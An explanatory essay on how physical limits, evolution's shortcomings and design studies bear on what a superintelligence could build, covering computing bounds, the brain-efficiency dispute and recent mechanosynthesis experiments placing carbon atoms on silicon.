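Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar bound in 1962. His formula, mc²/h, where h is Planck's constant, gives about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for a kilogram, a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Lloyd notes that critics have said such derivations rest on a misreading of the uncertainty principle. His own version relies on a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin.

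Lloyd's laptop would be impractical because it would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory of about 2 × 10³¹ bits would be a plasma at nearly 600 million degrees. Every computer also makes some errors, and erasing them gives off heat. Even with only one error in 10 billion operations, erasing them would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. This computer would run under far less extreme conditions, but reading out even 10²³ bits one after another, at a trillion bits a second, would take thousands of years.

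A Rubin processor is about 34 orders of magnitude slower than the theoretical laptop, whose speed is bounded only by energy and Planck's constant. The size of this gap doesn't help an engineer predict whether next year's processor could be twice as fast, because obstacles such as heat, errors and wiring limit what people can build long before they reach that bound.

Such bounds do rule out designing by checking every possibility. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Lloyd's limit for 4.5 billion years, the age of the Earth, could perform about 5 × 10⁹² operations. A machine with only 310 yes-or-no design choices has 2 × 10⁹³ possible versions, too many for this computer to check even at one operation each. A superintelligence would therefore have to dismiss most designs without checking them individually, as human engineers do.

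### Some fields have much less room

Other kinds of engineering are much closer to their limits than computing is. The table compares some of the best current machines and materials with their physical limits.

The motor is an industrial machine that ABB tested in 2017. The power station is Keadby 2 in England, which has Siemens Energy turbines. It burns gas in one turbine and uses the exhaust to make steam for another. Alta Devices made the solar cell from gallium arsenide, and Toray makes the carbon fibre. The limits on strength are the highest values measured in nearly perfect samples. Changgu Lee and colleagues tested graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, in 2008, and Sidney Brenner tested iron whiskers, which are hair-thin crystals, in 1956. The spacecraft is NASA's Parker Solar Probe, which picked up most of its speed by falling towards the Sun. The storage figure assumes a two-terabyte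 memory card that weighs a quarter of a gram.

| What is compared | Present figure | Limit | Limit ÷ present | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motor: electricity turned into work | 99.05% | 100% | 1.01 | ABB |
| Solar cell with one light-absorbing material: sunlight turned into electricity | 29.1% | 33.7% | 1.16 | Alta Devices |
| Gas-fired power station: heat turned into electricity | about 64% | about 85% (Carnot, from 1,900 K to 290 K) | 1.3 | Siemens Energy |
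| Strength of carbon fibre | 8 GPa | 130 GPa | 16 | Toray; Lee |
| Strength of ordinary structural steel | 0.35 GPa | 13 GPa | 37 | Brenner |
| Speed of a spacecraft | 192 km/s | 300,000 km/s | 1,600 | NASA |
| 8-bit operations per joule | 7 × 10¹² | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 4 million | NVIDIA; Forethought |
| Bits stored per kilogram | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 10²⁵ (one per atom) | over 100 million | Lloyd |

GPa stands for gigapascals. A rod one square millimetre across with a strength of 1 GPa can hold up about 100 kg.

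Even a superintelligence will not build a motor that gets 1% more work from the same electricity than ABB's did. Its motors could still be much lighter or cheaper, because this limit covers only efficiency.

The solar row shows how engineers can get past a limit by changing the design. A cell with one absorbing material can't use photons with too little energy to free an electron in it, and it loses any energy above that amount as heat. William Shockley and Hans Queisser first calculated the resulting limit in 1961. A cell with two stacked materials divides the light between them and wastes less. In 2025 the Chinese company LONGi reached 34.85% efficiency with a cell made of silicon and a perovskite, more than any single-material cell could achieve in ordinary sunlight.

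Materials are weaker than their bonds because they contain flaws. A small crack concentrates the load on the few bonds at its tip, which break one after another. In metals, defects in the crystal let planes of atoms slip past each other. Lee's graphene samples were about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, small enough to have no serious flaws. A cable contains vastly more bonds, so it is more likely to have a serious flaw somewhere. The measurements show that carbon bonds can bear 130 GPa, but not that anyone could make a kilometre of cable that strong.

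### From room to capability

A gap of six orders of magnitude between present engineering and a physical limit shows how much improvement physics allows. It doesn't show that a superintelligence could close the gap, how much that would cost, or how long it would take.

Iron whiskers have been around for 70 years, and physicists have known about their strength throughout, but builders still use steel that is only a few per cent as strong. Nuclear power shows that getting closer to a physical limit may have little effect on cost. Splitting the nuclei in a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about three million times as much energy as burning a kilogram of coal, and engineers found a way to do it in 1942. Electricity from reactors has never been close to three million times cheaper, because most of the money goes on building the plant.

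We also can't infer from the size of the gap when engineering will reach the limits. Ho and colleagues report that the number of operations per joule doubled about every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, and every 2.7 years after that. At the slower rate, chips would need about 21 years to improve 207-fold and about 60 years to reach Forethought's limit. But that rate reflects human engineers working with human budgets. A superintelligence might go much faster, though Davidson and colleagues write that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches the limits.

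Even so, engineers have often found ways to improve a technology when physical limits left room for it. A doubling every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 is 36 doublings, an improvement of about 70 billion times, and nobody in 1946 could have described the chips that achieved it. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 turned less than 1% of its fuel's energy into work, while Keadby 2 converts 64%. Lloyd says there is "no guarantee" that anyone will reach his limits, but he warns against dismissing the possibility, given how well human ingenuity has done in the past.

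Past progress toward physical limits is a reasonable argument for expecting large gains in computing, but the examples all come from fields where people succeeded. In those fields, each small improvement was useful by itself. A mine owner would pay for a pump that burned a third less coal, and a slightly better chip earned the money to develop the next one. A kilometre of flawless carbon cable is harder to develop this way if every version before the last is no better than ordinary fibre. A superintelligence might be willing to work through many useless versions, but it would still need materials, time and someone to fund the work. A working example, such as the brain's low energy use in the case of computing, is therefore better evidence than distance from a physical limit alone, because it shows that at least one path exists.

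## What living things show about possible machines

People who debate what a superintelligence could build often use living things as examples. They argue that organisms already do things no factory can, which shows that machines with those abilities are possible. They also argue that natural selection is a limited designer, so a better one should be able to improve on its results.

### Factories that copy themselves

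Many strains of algae double their numbers in 10 to 20 hours, and one recently developed strain takes just over two, according to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An alga builds a copy of itself from water, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals, using sunlight for power. Algae soon run short of light or nutrients, so they can't keep doubling for long. Without such limits, the descendants of one cell a thousandth of a millimetre wide, doubling every 12 hours, would outweigh the Earth after about 66 days.

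Inside the alga, as in every other cell, ribosomes build the proteins. A ribosome is a molecular machine of more than 100,000 atoms that follows coded instructions:

1. The cell copies a gene from its DNA onto a strand of messenger RNA.
2. The ribosome moves along the strand and reads its letters three at a time.
3. A small carrier molecule that matches those three letters brings one of 20 kinds of amino acid.
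4. The ribosome joins the amino acid to a growing chain, which folds up into a protein.

Yudkowsky and Soares call ribosomes universal factories, at least for the building blocks of life. A ribosome makes only protein, but some proteins assemble other materials, which is how organisms make bone and wood.

A chain of 300 amino acids has 20³⁰⁰, or about 10³⁹⁰, possible sequences. Perhaps 10⁴⁰ cells have ever lived, so evolution has tried only a tiny fraction of these sequences, and many useful proteins have probably never existed.

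### Why evolution leaves room for improvement

Natural selection keeps a change only if it helps now, or at least does little harm, so organisms keep old designs that no longer suit their bodies. The nerve that controls a giraffe's larynx runs down the neck, loops round the main artery near the heart and comes back up, covering about 15 feet. In the giraffe's fish ancestors, the same nerve took a direct route to the gills. Rerouting it in a giraffe would take several genetic changes, each useless without the others.

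Yudkowsky and Soares consider an improvement that needs five gene variants, each carried by a tenth of the population. Only one animal in 100,000 will have all five, and its offspring will mostly lose the combination because they get half their genes from the other parent.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, freely rotating wheels have evolved only three times, and all three are molecular. They attribute this rarity to the lack of an evolutionary path to a wheel on which every step is useful. That explanation is reasonable for molecules, but the absence of wheeled animals is weaker evidence for it, since an animal's wheel would need a blood supply that didn't twist and ground flat enough to roll on.

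Even a helpful mutation spreads slowly. Suppose that a gene variant gives its carriers a reproductive advantage of s, so that s = 0.03 means 3% more offspring. If a share x of the population has the variant, that share grows each generation by about

s × x × (1 − x)

This makes ln(x/(1 − x)) rise by about s per generation. In a population of N, the variant starts in one individual, where the logarithm is close to −ln N. It has almost finished spreading when only one individual lacks it, where the logarithm is close to +ln N. The time it takes is therefore

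2 ln(N)/s generations

Most helpful mutations never get that far, because the first few carriers may die or fail to breed by bad luck. *fixation of new alleles* gives a formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura for the chance that a variant takes over. For a single new copy in a species with one copy of each gene, it becomes

(1 − e^(−2s))/(1 − e^(−2Ns))

In a large population, the probability that a new beneficial mutation spreads to every member is close to 2s, where s is the mutation's selective advantage. When s = 0.03, the probability is 5.8%, so about 94 of every 100 such mutations disappear.

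| Population | Generations to spread, s = 0.03 | Generations to spread, s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 768 | 2,303 |
| 1,000,000 | 921 | 2,763 |

Yudkowsky and Soares give 768 generations for the smaller population and 2,763 for the larger, both with a 3% advantage. The second number is wrong because it is for a 1% advantage. With the same advantage, a population ten times as large takes only 20% longer.

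The formula is also approximate. A more exact version in *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* gives about 620 and 770 generations for a 3% advantage, and *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation* (Charlesworth, 2019) finds that the time can vary a lot from case to case, even in very large populations.

The time these generations take varies widely between species. At 25 years per generation, 921 generations take about 23,000 years. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes goes through 768 generations in about 11 days. The slow spread of mutations is therefore a good reason to expect poor design in giraffes and people, but a much weaker reason to expect it in microbes, which include the self-copying factories in the first half of the argument.

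Microbes also evolve useful combinations of mutations more easily. In each generation, ten billion bacteria produce roughly one new copy of every possible single-letter change to their DNA. A change that is useless alone may survive in a few cells until a second one makes it useful.

*Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022), a textbook chapter by the biologist Michael Lynch, describes how large populations can lose helpful mutations. When several arise in different cells at about the same time, they compete, and some die out. Over 60,000 generations in the laboratory, populations of the bacterium *E. coli* became only about 30% fitter on average, and the gains shrank over time.

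Lynch's chapter also gives a limit on how finely selection can tune a design. Chance outweighs any advantage much smaller than 1/Nₑ, where Nₑ is the effective population size, roughly the number of individuals that contribute to the next generation. Nₑ ranges from about 10⁴ in some large animals to 10⁹ in some microbes. Selection may therefore have almost no effect on a change that makes one of these large animals 0.001% more successful, while the same change in a bacterium would probably spread if it survived its first few generations. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* warns biologists against assuming that every trait is the best possible, though it accepts that selection often gets close.

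### Comparing organisms with machines

Engineers have already beaten organisms at many things. The table uses rounded record or typical figures.

| Property | Living things | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in level flight | common swift, 110 km/h | SR-71 aircraft, 3,500 km/h |
| Load carried in flight | eagle, about 7 kg | An-225 aircraft, about 250 tonnes |
| Switching | fastest neurons, about 1,000 times a second | computer chips, billions of times a second |
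| Strength | spider silk, just over 1 GPa; limpet teeth, about 5 GPa | carbon fibre, 8 GPa |
| Copying itself from simple materials | algae, 2 to 20 hours | none can |
| Repair | a broken bone heals in weeks | usually needs a mechanic and spare parts |

Yudkowsky and Soares say that aircraft carry 10,000 times as much as birds at more than ten times the speed. Both comparisons hold, but for different aircraft. The An-225 cargo plane could carry that much, but it was only about eight times as fast as a swift.

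One proposed explanation for why flesh isn't as strong as steel is that evolution had an easier time with weak materials. On this account, the forces that fold a protein into shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond or iron. This makes proteins weak, but it also lets a mutation alter one slightly without ruining it. The explanation is plausible for most tissue, but protein doesn't have to be weak, since spider silk is also protein and is about three times as strong as ordinary structural steel.

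Organisms are far better than machines at making copies of themselves. An alga can reproduce in a pond, but a modern chip factory, which costs over $10 billion and depends on thousands of suppliers, can't produce another chip factory. Each machine in the table outperforms organisms on one or two measures but relies on mines, furnaces and a large workforce, so none of them shows that an engineer could build a machine as self-sufficient as an alga.

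### Biological machines close to their limits

Even a better designer could improve little on some parts of living cells, at least in energy efficiency. The best-known example is ATP synthase, which makes ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. Protons flow through a ring in a membrane and turn it, much as water turns a wheel. The ring turns a shaft inside a barrel of six protein units, and each full turn forces the barrel to make three molecules of ATP. *Thermodynamics and kinetics of the FoF1-ATPase* recounts how researchers proved the rotation in 1997 by attaching a glowing filament to the shaft and watching it spin under a microscope.

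Kubo, Niina and Takada (2020) simulated the yeast version in *Molecular dynamics simulation of proton-transfer coupled rotations in ATP synthase FO motor* and found that each proton turns the ring by 36°, so a full turn takes ten. In the best conditions, the part driven by protons passed on about 90% of their energy. A rough calculation for the whole machine gives a similar result. At a typical membrane voltage of 0.18 volts, ten protons supply about 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and the three molecules of ATP they produce store about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or 87% of that. No machine could improve on this efficiency by more than about 15%, though a different one might be faster or tougher.

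The ribosome also uses energy efficiently. Choosing one of 20 amino acids settles about 4.3 bits, which requires at least 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at room temperature by Landauer's limit on erasing information. The cell uses four molecules of ATP for each amino acid, about 25 times that minimum energy. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017) describes this as about one order of magnitude above the limit and several orders of magnitude better than the best supercomputers.

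*Dissipation during the Gating Cycle of the Bacterial Mechanosensitive Ion Channel* points out that part of that energy goes into the chemical bond between the amino acids, so the gap isn't all waste. The same paper finds that a bacterial valve that opens when the cell is about to burst gives off heat close to Landauer's limit. Copying DNA is about two orders of magnitude above the limit. *Impedance Matching and the Choice Between Alternative Pathways* puts biological molecules in general at 20 to 10,000 times the ideal minimum, which still makes them the most efficient systems known.

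There may be no similar limit on self-copying as a whole. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England (2012) derived the minimum heat that a self-copying system must give off, based partly on how fast it grows and how long it lasts, and argued that this minimum is relevant to real bacteria. *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024) disputes that relevance. England's inequality compares growth with its exact reverse, in which a copy turns back into its ingredients. The later paper argues that no replicator can undergo both processes at rates proportional to its numbers without violating thermodynamics. If so, the inequality doesn't limit how fast an artificial factory could copy itself.

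Natural selection seems to do best where a small saving matters a lot to a huge population. Making proteins uses up to two thirds of the ATP in fast-growing *E. coli*, according to *The protein translation machinery is expressed for maximal efficiency in Escherichia coli*. A 1% saving there would free about 0.7% of the cell's ATP, which is enough for selection to act on. By contrast, few giraffes die because of their long laryngeal nerve, so selection to shorten it is weak. But algae depend entirely on photosynthesis and still store only a few per cent of the sunlight that reaches them, while good solar cells turn over a quarter of it into electricity. The comparison is a little unfair because algae use the light to make more algae, but it shows that a process can be vital for billions of years and still have plenty of room for improvement.

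### The dispute over the brain

How much room the brain leaves for improvement is more controversial. Yudkowsky has estimated that its efficiency is about six orders of magnitude below the thermodynamic limit, partly because every signal moves thousands of ions across a membrane and the cell must then pump them back. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for its size. If he is right, engineers who match the brain's efficiency will already have made most of the possible gains in ordinary hardware, and an AI system would find it harder to improve quickly by redesigning its own chips.

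Cannell allows about 1 electronvolt (eV) of energy for a reliable switch, because one that uses only Landauer's minimum, about 0.02 eV, is so easily disturbed by heat that it is wrong almost half the time. He treats a synapse, the junction between two neurons, as a device that multiplies two numbers by letting charged particles through. This process is so noisy that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles. He also treats a wire as a row of tiny tiles, each of which must use energy to pass the bit on.

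A writer called DaemonicSigil rejected all three steps in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*.

| Minimum energy | Cannell | DaemonicSigil |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit reliably | about 1 eV | about 0.02 eV |
| One 8-bit multiplication | about 6,000 eV | under 0.32 eV |
| Sending a bit along 1 mm of wire | 10 to 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ J) | no minimum |

The reply accepts that a reliable bit may need a larger store of energy, but says that a computer can recover most of it afterwards. It also points out that nothing in physics requires a multiplication to use noisy particles. A digital circuit that erased only its two 8-bit inputs would lose 0.02 eV for each of the 16 bits. Moving a bit needn't use any energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

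Most of the disagreement comes from the figures for multiplication. If the brain does 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second, the minimum power it needs is 0.1 to 1 watt by Cannell's figure and 5 to 50 millionths of a watt by DaemonicSigil's. Cannell puts the brain's actual use at about 10 watts, which is 10 to 100 times Cannell's minimum and 200,000 to 2 million times DaemonicSigil's. The larger ratio is close to Yudkowsky's estimate.

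*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the results of a contest on the question. One winner calculated that a 100-metre coaxial cable could lose as little as about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, far below Cannell's supposed minimum of 10. This shows that the minimum isn't a law of physics, though the cable is over two centimetres thick and a wire as thin as a nerve fibre might not do as well. Another winner, Steven Byrnes, objected that the voltage along a short wire rises everywhere at once, so there are no separate bits for the tiles to copy. The organiser, who had been sympathetic to Cannell, came to think the tile model was "likely invalid".

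Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, not reversible ones, and agreed that he should say so more often. This concession matters a lot for what a superintelligence could eventually build, but less for what engineers could do with today's chips. An ordinary multiplier has too many wasteful gates to reach DaemonicSigil's 0.32 eV.

Other evidence suggests that the brain works well for its materials but falls far short of what physics allows. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* explains that nerve fibres are about as thin as they can be, because ion channels opening at random would set off false signals in thinner ones. But one nerve impulse uses about a billion molecules of ATP, according to *Proteinoid Computing on Olivine Substrates*, which is tens of billions of times Landauer's limit for a bit. An impulse does more than send one bit, since it can reach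 thousands of synapses, but the physicist David Wolpert still expects the way neurons send a bit to be very far from the theoretical limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020).

Energy efficiency doesn't limit a superintelligence's engineering much. Cannell's conclusion about the brain's efficiency covers a machine that runs on 10 watts and stays cool at a radius of 10 cm, because a skull and a diet impose those conditions. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as ten million brains. Cannell also agrees there is a strong case that the brain is inefficient at recent tasks such as multiplying large numbers. Designing machines is also a recent task, and nobody has shown that human brains are close to the best possible at it.

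### Properties found together and properties found apart

A single alga is microscopic, runs on sunlight, follows coded instructions, repairs itself, and copies itself within hours from cheap materials at ordinary temperatures. Forecasters therefore know that one object can have all these properties.

No single living system combines biology's other useful properties. Spiders make strong silk but take weeks or months to mature. The human brain learns engineering on about 10 watts but takes some 20 years to grow and train. ATP synthase is extremely efficient, but it can't copy itself without the rest of the cell. No organism has the strength of carbon fibre or the switching speed of a chip.

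Some of these properties may be hard to combine. Cells can take proteins apart and rebuild them at room temperature partly because weak forces hold proteins in shape, whereas carbon fibre is made in furnaces at over 1,000 °C. Algae don't show that strong, diamond-like machines could multiply as algae do, so the case for such machines has to rest on calculation.

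## Design studies of technologies that cannot yet be built

Exploratory engineering is the engineer K. Eric Drexler's name for using known physical law to design and analyse devices that nobody can yet build. Tsiolkovsky's rocket calculation of 1903 was an early example. People who think a microscopic diamond factory could copy itself have used the method to design parts of one on paper and calculate how they would behave.

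An exploratory engineer may use only established physical laws, and must assume an unfavourable value for any uncertain quantity and add a margin. Ordinary engineers can't be this conservative, because a competitor will sell something lighter and cheaper. Exploratory engineers only want to show that a machine could work, so they can make it ten times heavier than necessary and choose a clumsy mechanism because it is easier to analyse. A successful study therefore gives a lower bound on capability.

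A design study concludes that a device is feasible without predicting when it will be built. Epoch AI uses the term for studies that work out a detailed and plausible engineering pathway to a technology, which is harder than describing the finished machine. In molecular manufacturing, the most disputed case, descriptions of the finished machine are much better than those of the pathway to it.

### Building with reactive molecules

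Mechanosynthesis is building molecules by mechanically moving reactive parts into place, whereas chemists usually mix ingredients and let the molecules collide at random. A tool carrying a few atoms touches a chosen spot on the workpiece, the atoms bond there, and the tool withdraws to pick up more. Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) analysed factories in which vast numbers of these tools would work in parallel.

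The most obvious difficulty is heat, which makes everything shake at this scale. Drexler treated a mechanical arm as a spring. If the arm has stiffness κ, and k is Boltzmann's constant, then at temperature T its tip wobbles in each direction by typically

√(kT/κ)

The chance that the tip is more than a distance d to the side of its target at a given moment is

e^(−κd²/2kT)

The table applies these formulas at room temperature, with d set to 0.1 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nm apart.

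| Stiffness of the arm (newtons per metre) | Typical wobble | Chance of being more than 0.1 nm off target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 nm | 30% |
| 10 | 0.020 nm | 1 in 175,000 |
| 25 | 0.013 nm | 1 in 13 trillion |

Drexler's *Nanosystems* describes an arm about 100 nm long with a stiffness of roughly 25 newtons per metre. An arm that misses its target a third of the time would almost never miss if it were 25 times stiffer, so Drexler preferred diamond-like materials to floppy ones like protein. He calculated that such arms could perform about a million operations a second, and that a factory built from them could double its own equipment in under three hours.

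The formula for the wobble is standard physics that nobody seriously disputes, but it covers only errors of position. A tool can reach exactly the right spot and still react in the wrong way, depending on which atoms are involved.

### An artificial red blood cell

In 1998, Robert Freitas, who has worked on medical uses of molecular machines since the 1990s, published one of the most detailed designs, an artificial red blood cell. The cell would be a hollow, diamond-like sphere one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) wide, made of about 18 billion atoms. Pumps on its surface would fill it with oxygen in the lungs, at up to 1,000 times atmospheric pressure, and release the oxygen in the tissues. Glucose from the blood would power the pumps. Freitas calculated that the cell could deliver 236 times as much oxygen per unit volume as natural red cells.

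A rough calculation shows where a number like that comes from:

1. A red cell has a volume of about 90 cubic micrometres and contains about 270 million molecules of haemoglobin, each of which can carry four oxygen molecules. That is about 12 million oxygen molecules per cubic micrometre.
2. At 1,000 atmospheres and body temperature, a cubic micrometre of oxygen gas contains roughly 13 billion molecules. The simple gas law gives nearly twice as many, but it ignores the space that the molecules themselves take up.
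3. To carry 236 times as much as a red cell, the device needs 2.8 billion molecules per cubic micrometre of its volume. The oxygen tank therefore has to fill only about 22% of the device, which leaves room for pumps, a computer and a second tank for carbon dioxide.

The wall also has to hold. In a thin sphere the stress in the wall is

pressure × radius / (2 × thickness)

At a pressure of 0.1 gigapascals (GPa), a tank with a radius of 500 nm and a wall 5 nm thick has a wall stress of 5 GPa. Carbon fibre withstands 8 GPa, and flawless diamond much more, so the tank doesn't need a thicker wall or a lower pressure. The estimate is also cautious because a resting person's red cells release only about a quarter of their oxygen, whereas pumps could empty the tank almost completely.

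The analysis of the tank is good exploratory engineering, but the tank is also the easiest part to analyse. Each device requires placing 18 billion atoms, and a useful dose would contain trillions of devices. If each operation placed two atoms, a single tool performing one operation a second would need about 285 years to build one device. At Drexler's rate of a million operations a second, it would need two and a half hours. The value of the design therefore depends almost entirely on whether mechanosynthesis works, and how fast.

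### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought mechanosynthesis, the use of mechanical tools to position atoms and build molecules, could not work. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article in a newsletter on cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them), recounts his dispute with Drexler, which ended with a published exchange in 2003. Smalley had two main objections. The first was that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, and there isn't room near the reaction for enough "fingers" to control them all. The second was that an atom that sticks to a tool firmly enough to be carried may not come off again.

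Drexler replied that he had never proposed a separate finger for each atom. A tool would hold a small reactive group by an ordinary chemical bond, and the tool's shape and the energies of the possible reactions would determine which one occurred. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes already direct reactions without fingers. Smalley answered that they do so in water, and that a machine limited to the chemistry of life could not make things like steel or silicon chips.

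Smalley's argument is strong against a machine that can build anything, but much weaker against one that uses only a short list of reactions its designers have tested, because each reaction needs only one working tool.

Computer simulations show that the sticky finger is still a real problem. Freitas, his colleague Ralph Merkle and others simulated a tool that uses two germanium atoms to carry a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface. Lowering the pair onto the diamond released about 3 electronvolts (eV) of energy, so it bonded easily. Lifting the tool away again took about 5 eV, and the carbon pair could come off with the tool slightly more easily than it could stay behind. The simulated tool failed in four out of five attempts, and a version with silicon atoms failed every time. In a later simulation, which the researchers considered more accurate, the germanium tool succeeded every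 time. Both simulations were reasonable, but they disagree so much that an experiment is needed to find out whether the tool would work.

The US National Academies reached a similar conclusion in 2006, when they reviewed the government's nanotechnology programme on Congress's orders. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, which quotes the review at length, the review committee thought self-assembling molecules could make simple products but probably not complex ones, because the chance of an error grows with the number of parts. It found no experimental results that would allow a reliable prediction of the speed, efficiency or error rates of systems like Drexler's, and it recommended experiments. Drexler has called these recommendations favourable, and they did support doing the research, but the committee did not endorse his numbers.

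A more specific set of objections comes from chemistry and applies to tiny machines that would copy themselves in the open, as bacteria do:

- The highly reactive molecules that build diamond need a vacuum. A microscopic compartment would leak gas each time material passed in or out, and pumping it empty again would cost more energy than a competing bacterium spends.
- Without water between them, small parts cling together, because the attraction between surfaces matters more as objects shrink.
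- Catalysts such as enzymes work by changing shape, which a rigid diamond machine can't do.
- A machine inside a diamond shell has no easy way to take the shell apart again at ordinary temperatures, so it is hard to see how it could grow and divide.

These are good reasons to doubt that a diamond machine could outcompete bacteria in the environments where bacteria live. They are weaker reasons to doubt a desktop factory, which could have one large vacuum chamber, electric power and a supply of purified chemicals. People already make computer chips in vacuum chambers. The claim about catalysts applies to both kinds of machine, and experimenters can test it.

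### The Nanofactory Collaboration

Freitas and Merkle started working towards a diamond factory in 2000. By 2010 their informal group, the Nanofactory Collaboration, had 25 participants at 13 institutions in four countries. Its most useful work was a three-year computer analysis, finished in 2007, of 65 reaction sequences and nine tools that together could in principle build diamond, graphene and the tools themselves. The analysis also covered unwanted reactions that might happen along the way.

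In 2023 a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations reviewed what the Collaboration had achieved. The scientific papers on its publication list were all theoretical or computational. Its timetable had called for programmable assembly, with many tools working in parallel, by 2023 and for commercial factories by 2030. It was still far from the first goal.

The group had one experimental partner, Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, who had earlier criticised Drexler's ideas in detail. Moriarty's team gave up on diamond after ten months, mainly because individual atoms on a diamond surface are extremely hard to image. Without an image, nobody can tell whether an atom has gone where it should. The team switched to silicon and used a microscope tip to flip pairs of atoms back and forth, which is a kind of mechanical switch but doesn't build anything.

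Researchers had spent years calculating the best tool for diamond without mentioning this problem. Nothing in physics forbids such an image, so the problem isn't a flaw in the feasibility argument. Design studies tend to miss this sort of obstacle because it concerns the route to the machine rather than the finished machine. The reviewer concluded that the field was close to dead and guessed that factories of Drexler's kind would take at least 60 more years at the current rate of research, if they ever arrived.

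### Placing and removing single atoms

The field was more active than its publications suggested. Some of its researchers had moved to Nanofactory Corporation (now CBN Nano Technologies), which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017, according to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a post by one of Nanofactory's scientists. In a post about *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), the company's first experimental paper on its tools, the same scientist explains that the group had for years filed patent applications instead of submitting journal articles.

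Researchers had already moved individual atoms with scanning probe microscopes, which pass a sharp tip over a surface. IBM researchers spelled out their company's initials with xenon atoms on nickel around 1990, and a Japanese group removed and replaced selected silicon atoms by purely mechanical force in 2003. But nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the end of an ordinary tip are arranged, and the arrangement can change when the tip touches something, so these tips aren't reliable enough for chemistry.

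CBN's solution was to swap the two sides, as Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) described in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. The moving part is a silicon chip whose atomically flat end is the workpiece. Thousands of identical molecules stand on the surface opposite. Each has three legs, a rigid cage and, at the top, two carbon atoms capped by an iodine atom. As the chip passes over a molecule, a small electric current between them produces an image of the chip, and the same molecule can then serve as the tool.

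To place carbon, the operators go through these steps in a vacuum at 4 K (−269 °C):

1. They use a molecule to image the chip, which has a coating of hydrogen atoms, and remove two of the hydrogens with pulses of voltage. This leaves two reactive spots.
2. They knock the iodine cap off the molecule, away from the building site, which exposes the reactive carbon.
3. They line the carbon up with the two spots, turn the voltage to zero and bring the surfaces together in steps of 0.05 nm, taking an image after each step, until a reaction occurs.
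4. They pull the surfaces apart. If all goes well, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks and the carbon pair stays on the chip.
5. They move to a fresh molecule and use it to inspect the result.

Barrera and colleagues removed single hydrogen atoms from the chip mechanically. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues then placed pairs of carbon atoms, including nine pairs arranged in an X, and joined pairs into four-atom chains (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). A month later, Blue, Morin and colleagues reported removing silicon atoms from a chip without the hydrogen coating (*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, 2026).

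| Operation | Successes | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% | Cowie and colleagues |
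| Remove one silicon atom at 4 K | 63 of 63 | 100% | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove one silicon atom at 77 K | 100 of 100 | 100% | Blue and colleagues |

The silicon results came from a redesigned tool. On bare silicon, the original molecule left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others it pulled out a silicon atom instead. After Blue and colleagues shortened the molecule's legs and replaced the germanium atom in its cage with carbon, which binds the carbon pair more tightly, the tool never left its carbon behind.

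This answers Smalley's objections for a few reactions. The tools hold on and let go when their designers want them to, and they work without water or an enzyme's changes of shape. Calculation alone would not have shown this. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the bond they wanted to break takes 5.200 eV and the one they wanted to keep takes 5.139 eV. On those figures the wrong bond should break slightly more easily, yet the right one broke nearly every time.

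We can conclude much less about factories from these experiments. If each of the four steps in Cowie's sequence succeeds at the measured rate, the whole sequence succeeds about 70% of the time. At 93% per step, a sequence of a hundred steps would succeed about once in 1,400 attempts. Even 163 consecutive successes are compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%. Inspection helps, and Blue and colleagues found and removed a stray silicon atom that one operation had left behind. But each tool works only once and nobody has reloaded one, while the Collaboration's scheme depends on reloading. The structures are also tiny and lie on silicon, not diamond.

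All these results are preprints from one company, with Freitas and Merkle among the authors. Biostasis, which is sympathetic to Drexler, includes independent replication, automation and running many tools at once among the work still to be done. Automation may be the closest to being achieved. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules.

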